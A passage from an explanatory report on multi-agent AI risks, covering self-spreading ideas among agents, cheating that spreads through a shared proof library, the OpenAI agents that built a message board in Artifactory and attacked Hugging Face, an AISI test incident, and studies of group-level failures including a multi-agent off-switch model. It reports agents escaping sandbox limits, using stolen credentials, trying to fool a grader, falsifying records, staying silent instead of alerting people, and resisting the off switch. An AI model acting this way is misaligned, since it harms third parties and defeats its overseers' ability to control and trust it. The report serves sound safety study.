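A working cheat is useful to the next agent, but a belief or goal unrelated to the task needs persuasion to spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. The researchers had a language model write texts containing such ideas, tested how well the texts spread, and had the model revise the most successful ones over several generations. Some texts expressed harmless ideas, such as a passion for whales, and others called for AI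 systems to dominate humans.

The first experiment placed one infected agent among five clean ones working on a shared coding project. The infected agent could only send messages, but the others could write files and keep notes for later sessions. The harmless ideas spread in all the models tested. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and wrote files promoting AI dominance, though truly harmful actions were rare.

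In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in files. Agents that copied the text of the idea into a file that the harness loads into their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that saved the text elsewhere, mostly because they never brought the idea up again.

Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them, even when the researchers tried to evolve texts that could overcome the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its own instructions. Agents with a task to do were also less susceptible than idle ones. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same methods failed to produce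 an idea that spread there. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is "real but currently limited".

Anderson also reads these results as evidence that the problem is easy to mitigate for now, but adds that they may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would arise and spread in real groups of agents. The researchers produced the texts with a fairly simple procedure and tuned them mostly to two small, fast models. Texts from a determined attacker, or ideas that had developed over months in a large network, could probably be more effective.

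The warning's success doesn't extend to cheats that work. An agent can recognise a mind virus by its instructions to copy and forward the message, which a saved solution doesn't contain. Vaid's agents were also explicitly instructed from the start not to cheat, but most of them did once they had seen an accepted cheat.

### Open channels or isolation

Paglieri and colleagues do not think repairing the grader would be enough. According to The Next Web, they expect repeated repairs to become a contest that favours the cheats, who are faster and more persistent. They draw instead on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have rules that users helped to make, monitoring, penalties that rose with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

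They treat the library as a shared resource of this kind, which false proofs make less valuable to everyone. The whistleblowers monitored the library, but they had no way to dispute a claim, remove a false proof or penalise a cheat. Paglieri and colleagues argue that the channels that spread the cheating also made it possible to expose the cheats. The library displayed every accepted proof, so whistleblowers could discover the fraud. Without the library, prover-theta could still have cheated, but no other agent would have known. Agents that have no shared channel may also build one, as OpenAI's agents did on a message board inside a software store.

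Vaid's results support isolating agents, since agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a cheat accepted. Isolation would not have stopped the first of DeepMind's agents from cheating, but each of the others would have had to find the flaw for itself. The organisers could still have audited isolated agents, because they received every accepted proof and could have had a person or another model check them during the run. The whistleblowers mattered because nobody else was watching. Their success at spotting the fraud is a reason to let an auditor see everything, but not necessarily to let every agent do so.

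In other tests from Vaid, communication reduced cheating. In one team experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest warning in the team chat, and 2 after two warnings. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 30% were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents said nothing, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. However, nothing in the team chat or the networks labelled the cheat as accepted. When the record included that label, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% without it. In DeepMind's run, the grader had approved every false proof that entered the library, so the whistleblowers were disputing work the system had already accepted.

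Giving agents the power to penalise one another would make whistleblowers more effective, but cheats could use it too. Some of the infected agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding project urged others to lock out or overwrite agents that had not joined them. The agents in DeepMind's run competed for credit, so if they had been able to remove a rival's proof, they would have had a reason to remove honest proofs too. Ostrom's communities could rely on people who knew one another and would need the same water the next year. An agent in a 90-minute run has no such future to protect unless its developers give it a lasting identity and record.

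A store can also be partly open. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes shared memories that restrict which agents can read and write each part, and others that keep a full record of changes. A developer could hold new entries until an auditor has checked them and delete rejected ones completely, since Vaid's agents copied cheats that were labelled as rejected. Holding entries would slow honest agents that build on one another's proofs. In DeepMind's run, a half-hour delay would have kept the false proofs out of the library until the 27 minutes were over, but prover-theta could still have claimed many of the remaining problems itself or sent its method to other agents in direct messages.

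## The agents that built a message board and attacked Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 made their own channel, whereas the cheating in DeepMind's run spread through a library the researchers had built. The agents made the channel inside Artifactory, a repository meant only for software packages, which OpenAI hosted so that sandboxed agents could install software without direct internet access. Thousands of agents used the same copy, which did not keep their activity separate. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, so anything they exchanged there was unsanctioned coordination.

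Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the period from the spring onwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, and they did the analysis at OpenAI's offices.

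### From a missing file to a message board

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not reach. It tried to get online through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and wrote a note in Artifactory asking for it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun to add their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for Artifactory, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

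By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message-board activity and the disallowed internet access. Agents were still using a board a month later.

The next warning came from an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a specified flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. On 26 June, agents on these tasks gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

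The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control. It revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt copy online on 6 July, and the rebuild erased the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the board or why it mattered. Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) notes that this was before OpenAI had connected the shared communication with the agents' repeated attempts to get past their limits.

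Erasing the board did not change the model that most of these agents ran on, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when a board was available. The first new agents started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by about 16:00 the next day they were leaving one another messages again. That night, unaware of the first new board, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started another, which became the main one.

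### Five days in July

PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also offers to customers.

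The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents still spent much of the next few days trying to defeat the check they believed existed. Some tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version, while others looked for ways to alter their own records or interfere with the grader.

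The agents turned to Hugging Face as a possible source of clues about the grader. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it got the company's servers to return private data. Once another agent had confirmed the method, hundreds dropped their other projects to join, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board while it was growing. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

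The attack weakened early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, when it still didn't know which model was responsible.

OpenAI found out separately. On 19 July, its monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems, which staff traced to another ExploitGym run. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had also regained administrator rights, using keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory. As with the cheats in a shared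 library, the method remained available after the agents that developed it were gone.

### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 opened the board, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to the newcomer, which became the board's main coordinator. The coordinator reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

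This resembles an orchestrator with sub-agents, except that nobody had set it up and the coordinator did not control the whole group. Other agents made most of the assignments. When the attack on Hugging Face began, agents other than the coordinator took charge and divided the work into "lanes". The coordinator assigned some agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym tasks, but it seemed to drop the idea when they found none.

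The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of something, ask others to "hold", or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner didn't answer. Another agent had a copy, but the team had agreed that only the owner should write to that location. The agent with the copy looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent announced a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead.

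Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident and set off an unwanted action. Some agents responded by adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

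Some of the group's research required agents to risk their own tasks. An agent might shut down its own target software to see whether the easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent could no longer complete its task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently went ahead after another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help "hundreds". Other experiments ended badly. One agent tried to make its environment restart and never reported back, and the others warned against repeating the attempt.

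The agents often gave up less through these sacrifices than it might seem. Many volunteers had already seen a calculated flag and so believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first suggested leaving behind a script to report on the grader later deleted its own, because the script might have spoiled its submission. But other agents left such scripts knowing that they would never see the results. The agents seem to have usually put their own scores first while giving some weight to the group.

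Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, though nobody ran a solo baseline to test this. Agents were willing to cross boundaries even without the group. On 13 May, a single agent had already used someone else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file. The board added a division of labour and let hundreds of agents use a discovery within hours of one agent making it.

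Under the definition used here, the agents were colluding once they began working together to fool the grader. If they had succeeded, OpenAI would have had false measurements of what its models could do.

### Why agents joined and why they did not raise the alarm

Wijk and colleagues used AI analysts to label the motives in the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysts could assign several motives to each agent.

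| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents joined mainly to learn about the grader, and about 30 to find solutions or records. Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, so loyalty to the group doesn't explain why most of them joined, although such loyalty appears often elsewhere in the transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these motive labels carefully, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

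Explanations for the attack differ. *Deviant Machines* (2026) contrasts Hugging Face's conclusion, that the agents were looking for solutions, with a later statement from OpenAI that most of them already had the correct flag. OpenAI called the episode "a failed metagame". OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence about the grader better, because an agent that can calculate its flag has little reason to steal it.

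The agents generally knew that they were not supposed to hack Hugging Face. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that the investigators checked on this point, no agent concluded that the hacking was part of the task. One noted that it was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. In one case, the group's own rules prevented harm. An agent asked the board whether it could use a hijacked system to email a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

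A search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what other agents were doing, and none of those agents did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. In DeepMind's run, however, 24% of the agents raised the alarm. Those agents had a feedback channel, but they had also been explicitly warned against cheating and ran on a different model, so it is hard to know how much the channel mattered.

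### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to three main things: impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The evidence for the first is strong. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These are 22% of the total, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

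(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An agent on such a task usually found the message board while looking around its environment, after it had run out of legitimate options.

The second cause was how long the agents kept working. OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. OpenAI set the effort levels itself, so hard tasks taking longer doesn't explain all of this correlation. But an agent that runs for days also has more time to find a board that others have filled, so the correlation doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes an agent more inclined to collude.

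The third cause was the messages between agents, which drew them away from their assigned tasks. OpenAI traces these messages to training, where its models learn to work with sub-agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes that some models generalised this to other channels. In training, agents sometimes found notes in shared infrastructure, inferred that other agents were present and began to trade information. OpenAI illustrates this with a note in which an agent gives its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. Agents that traded information could score well, so training reinforced the behaviour. In one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

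Training also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. OpenAI told one agent to give a social media post a specific time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward.

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, provide some independent support for the explanation from training. They used publicly available models to rebuild four steps of the incident, running each step 64 times per model: writing to the shared store, asking other agents for help, sharing ways around the limits, and using those workarounds to reach outside systems. The first step was easy to reproduce. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, tried to get past its network limits in all 64 runs and expressed reservations about hacking in only two. It objected to making up the missing data in 47 runs, so it was not indifferent to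 rules in general.

Asking other agents for help was much rarer in all the models, but it became far more common when Slocum and colleagues added one line to the instructions, telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents. A line of text is only a rough substitute for training, and the "other agents" in this test were notes that a program wrote. Still, the result suggests that the public models were already willing to break the limits alone but were not inclined to involve one another. This may be changing, since in the step about sharing, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2% of runs, while its successor GLM 5.3 did so in 92% and often passed on what it had found.

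A rare step can still be very likely to happen somewhere in a large group. If each of n agents independently has a chance p of posting the first request for help, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making the first request, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 86%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a test with 64 runs could miss the behaviour that started the incident. After the first request, the other agents only have to find it and reply.

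OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". *Fixed or just hidden* (2026) objects that none of the components is unusual, and OpenAI's own timeline supports the objection. A break-in on this scale was new, but the coordination behind it happened several times. Agents built message boards in training runs in May, in evaluations in June, and again within a day of the restart in July.

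### Whether deployed agents would do the same

The agents in these tests had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. One Sol agent reproduced another agent's attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server.

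After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Using the instructions and harness from its coding product could cut the rate to less than 1% of the original. OpenAI also found that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. It calls these results preliminary and does not say how many runs it did or whether the agents could see a board full of other agents' messages. The board could make a large difference, since Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone and usually did so after seeing an accepted cheat.

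The benefit of a hundredfold reduction also depends on the number of agents. If it applied to the first request for help in the example above, each agent's chance of making that request would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The chance of at least one request would then be 2% among 20,000 agents, but 63% among a million. But deployed agents that belong to different customers would normally have no shared store to write to, which makes a message board much harder to start.

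Agents with ordinary safeguards sometimes overstep their limits. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents, most of which involved commercial products or real harm. Agents running on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the rebuilt environment lacked the hazard. Most of the incidents that had caused harm involved no attacker. However, the study defines an incident as a harmful action by an agent, so it is better evidence about the mistakes of individual agents than about groups of agents.

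OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI says it after studying the incident and improving its detection of exactly this behaviour. Moreover, the run continued in June even though responders had seen the board, so the problem then was not a lack of alarms. Hugging Face had a similar failure. *Deviant Machines* recounts that its security system correctly linked the first signs into an attack but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team.

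OpenAI has therefore changed both its monitoring and its response to alarms. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of the triggers for escalation. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluation runs for frontier models, removed Artifactory from the environment where these agents worked, and begun to expand training that teaches agents not to trust messages from unverified channels. It stopped all use of the main model on 25 July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

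### What the investigations could not settle

The independent investigation covered only seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI. It did not cover the events of May, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they have not independently confirmed its explanation of the causes or its claims about monitoring.

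OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text. They say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions, but OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a wish not to discourage future investigations affected some of their wording, but they stand by their findings.

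The amount of material was a larger problem. The investigators had six days to go through transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The dates, the number of messages and the outline of the attack are fairly secure because they can be checked against the board and other records. Claims that something was rare, such as attempts to deceive people or thoughts of reporting, depend more on the AI analysts.

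The two reports also seem to differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains this.

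### Separate test runs that found each other's work

A second incident that summer involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cyber-security challenge. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

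One agent caused most of the trouble. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The same report describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

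These agents were being assessed separately but coordinated without permission, and their coordination also spread through a store that other agents could read. It was far smaller than the OpenAI case, though, and AISI reports no coordinator, shared rules or division of labour. The agents also didn't have to escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI stopped it within about an hour of discovering it.

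Difficult tasks seem to have contributed to both incidents. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so that cannot be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit how they used the internet, and it is unsure when they understood that they were dealing with real people. Its summary does not give the number of agents that used the abandoned accounts or compare them with agents that never found any, so the effect of this coordination on the later runs is unknown.

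## Whether safe agents make a safe group

OpenAI and AISI both meant to assess agents one at a time, and in both cases the agents found one another's work. Developers use such assessments to decide whether a model is safe to release, including for use in teams. The argument against relying on them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test shows that an agent is safe only for the kinds of input in the test.
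2. In a group, many of an agent's inputs are other agents' outputs.
3. Some harms are properties of the whole group, and no single member commits them.
4. Tests of the members therefore do not establish that the group is safe.

A group of safe agents could well be safe, but the agents' individual test results are not enough to show that it is.

### How far a single-agent test reaches

A small change in what an agent reads can reverse its behaviour. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents work in turn on a simulated patient's case. One added risk scores, the next recommended the correct treatment from clinical guidelines, and a third, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended the wrong one. An auditor and a summariser then decided the final plan. They chose the correct treatment in all ten runs. In ten more runs,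 their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, while warning that authorities can be wrong, and they chose the wrong treatment every time. Someone who had tested the auditor only without that description would have passed it.

It is less clear how much a group's messages differ from ordinary test inputs. A coding agent reads much the same text whether a clear ticket comes from an orchestrator or a person. The difference grows when agents keep reacting to one another. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first, and any of them could have done the job harmlessly alone. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, in some cases with self-replicating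 malware, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of those, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. A truce doesn't guarantee that users get what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the language their instructions had specified.

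### Harms that no single agent commits

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each request was harmless, though a good single-agent test might have detected the high request rate.

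Huang and colleagues built a case in which even the rate is within the rules. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each may request between 2 and 8 units. If the total requested, T, exceeds 20, the server multiplies every request by (20/T)². The table shows how much one agent receives.

| What the other four request | It requests 4 | It requests 8 |
|---|---|---|
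| 4 units each | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 8 units each | 1.2 | 2.0 |

In both rows, an agent does better by asking for 8, but if all five do it, each gets 2 units instead of 4. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the agents' instructions, and overuse persisted in all of them. The version that made staying within capacity the main goal reduced overuse.

Copies of one model add to the problem because they tend to make the same choices, which can lead many agents to fail together. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared game project, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a harmless example from a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

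Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of faults. If p is that rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each fail 5% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.25% when their failures are independent (ρ = 0) and about 2.6% when ρ = 0.5. If they always fail together, it is 5%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Testing either reviewer alone gives a 5% failure rate in all three cases. Because of this kind of risk, Anderson argues that a monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

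Groups can also fail because members don't share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that showed it was worse were split among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, whichever model it ran on. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions, and groups running on the other models in only 17% to 36%.

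Some safety properties carry over from members to groups. If no agent sends data outside a company, the group doesn't either. If ten purchasing agents can each spend at most £1,000, together they can spend at most £10,000, which is a guarantee, though a loose one. A property does not carry over when it concerns a total, the independence of several judgements, or what separate pieces of work do when combined.

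### When each agent would wait but the pair would not

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including being switched off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that two agents can each be corrigible alone and yet incorrigible together. They extend a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The person knows what the action is worth and may block a harmful one, which gives the agent a reason to wait. But the person also makes mistakes, and approves an action worth u with probability

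e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means a more error-prone person. If the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent therefore defers when it is unsure of its estimate, but not when it is confident or expects the person to choose badly.

In the paper's example, a firm can run two advertising campaigns, with one agent in charge of each. If only one campaign runs, the profit is u₁ or u₂. If both run, they split the budget and the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. With σ = 1 and β = 1, each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If the other campaign were cancelled, each agent would wait for the marketing manager, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. The table gives the profit that each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

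| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 1 expects 0.39, but it can get 0.41 by launching without approval, because the manager can then no longer run campaign 2 alone. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, which would now give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both launching is the only stable outcome, and each agent expects less from it than from both waiting.

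The waiting condition explains the change. With campaign 2 running, adding campaign 1 changes the profit by

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.38, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit below which it would wait is now 0.32/2 = 0.16. The same calculation for both agents shows that launching together is stable whenever each expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other to lose as much, so the result does not depend on 0.48 being so close to the original limit.

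Corrigibility carries over from single agents to the group when their profits simply add up. The other campaign contributes the same amount whatever agent 1 does, so it doesn't affect agent 1's choice between acting and waiting. The same holds for any number of agents. A small departure from additive profits can break this guarantee. An agent that expects 0.4 from acting would wait if it were alone, but if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, its expected gain rises to 0.55 and it acts.

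The model assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs without changing their own. It also lets them override the manager's off switch. The manager's mistakes matter most. With β = 1, a manager who can only approve or cancel a campaign that would lose 0.48 approves it about 38% of the time. If the manager always picked the best option, neither agent could lose by waiting. Communication might also help. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two national cyber-defence systems that each get 6 points if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are stable, so the systems could do better by agreeing to wait.

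The result shows that a guarantee that holds for each agent may not hold for the pair, but it isn't a basis for predicting how often language models would behave this way. The single-agent guarantee is also fragile. The LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines a related model, in which an agent learns a person's goals by cooperating with them, and shows that minor changes, such as making human feedback burdensome, can make even one agent incorrigible.

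### Teams compared with one model

The other experiments by Huang and colleagues provide many examples of groups behaving badly, but with few runs of each. They tested 15 kinds of failure on models that are now old. The table summarises four of these kinds of failure.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for ten rounds and could send each other messages | Prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs |
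| An agent with a map told another what each square was worth; both put the team's score first and their own second | 72 of 128 reports were false |
| Seven agents relied on popular sources for a false story, three checked it properly, and another gave the verdict | The verdict was wrong in 6 of 10 runs |
| Two agents tried to pass a number in disguise past an agent that blocked numbers | They failed in all 10 runs |

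Not all of these results show that the group was at fault. The false reports came from one agent that misled another to improve its own score, so a single-agent test with a suitable partner might have found the same dishonesty. In the news test, nobody checked what one agent would have decided given the same ten opinions. Huang and colleagues conclude in the conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot by themselves prevent these failures. Their evidence mainly concerns warnings and other changes to the instructions, which leaves open what better training could do.

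*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team running on the same model across 12 tasks. In ten tasks, the agents wrote proposals for a business client, with situations taken from cases where US federal agencies had penalised companies. The other two were programming tasks: recommending news articles from a collection that included fake ones, and choosing which patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. In all 12, behaving well conflicted with the business goal.

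Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Another model scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents' proposals averaged 2.92 points higher than the teams'. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but excluding refusals still left a difference of 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal also preferred those from single agents, rating them 0.72 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams'.

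Transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. A manager split the work, and agents with a narrow part, such as financial projections, did it without considering the ethics of the whole task. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but the others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without comment. The team's organisation made little difference across 90 variations.

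Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table gives the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The gap almost disappeared in the proposals and the sepsis task but did not change in the news task, where the single agent and the team improved by the same amount. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so a team could not score much lower. GPT-5 mini often failed to follow the team's procedures, such as sending emails in the right format. Teams therefore do not always score lower on ethics than single agents, and a developer would have to measure the difference for each model and task.

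### Three explanations

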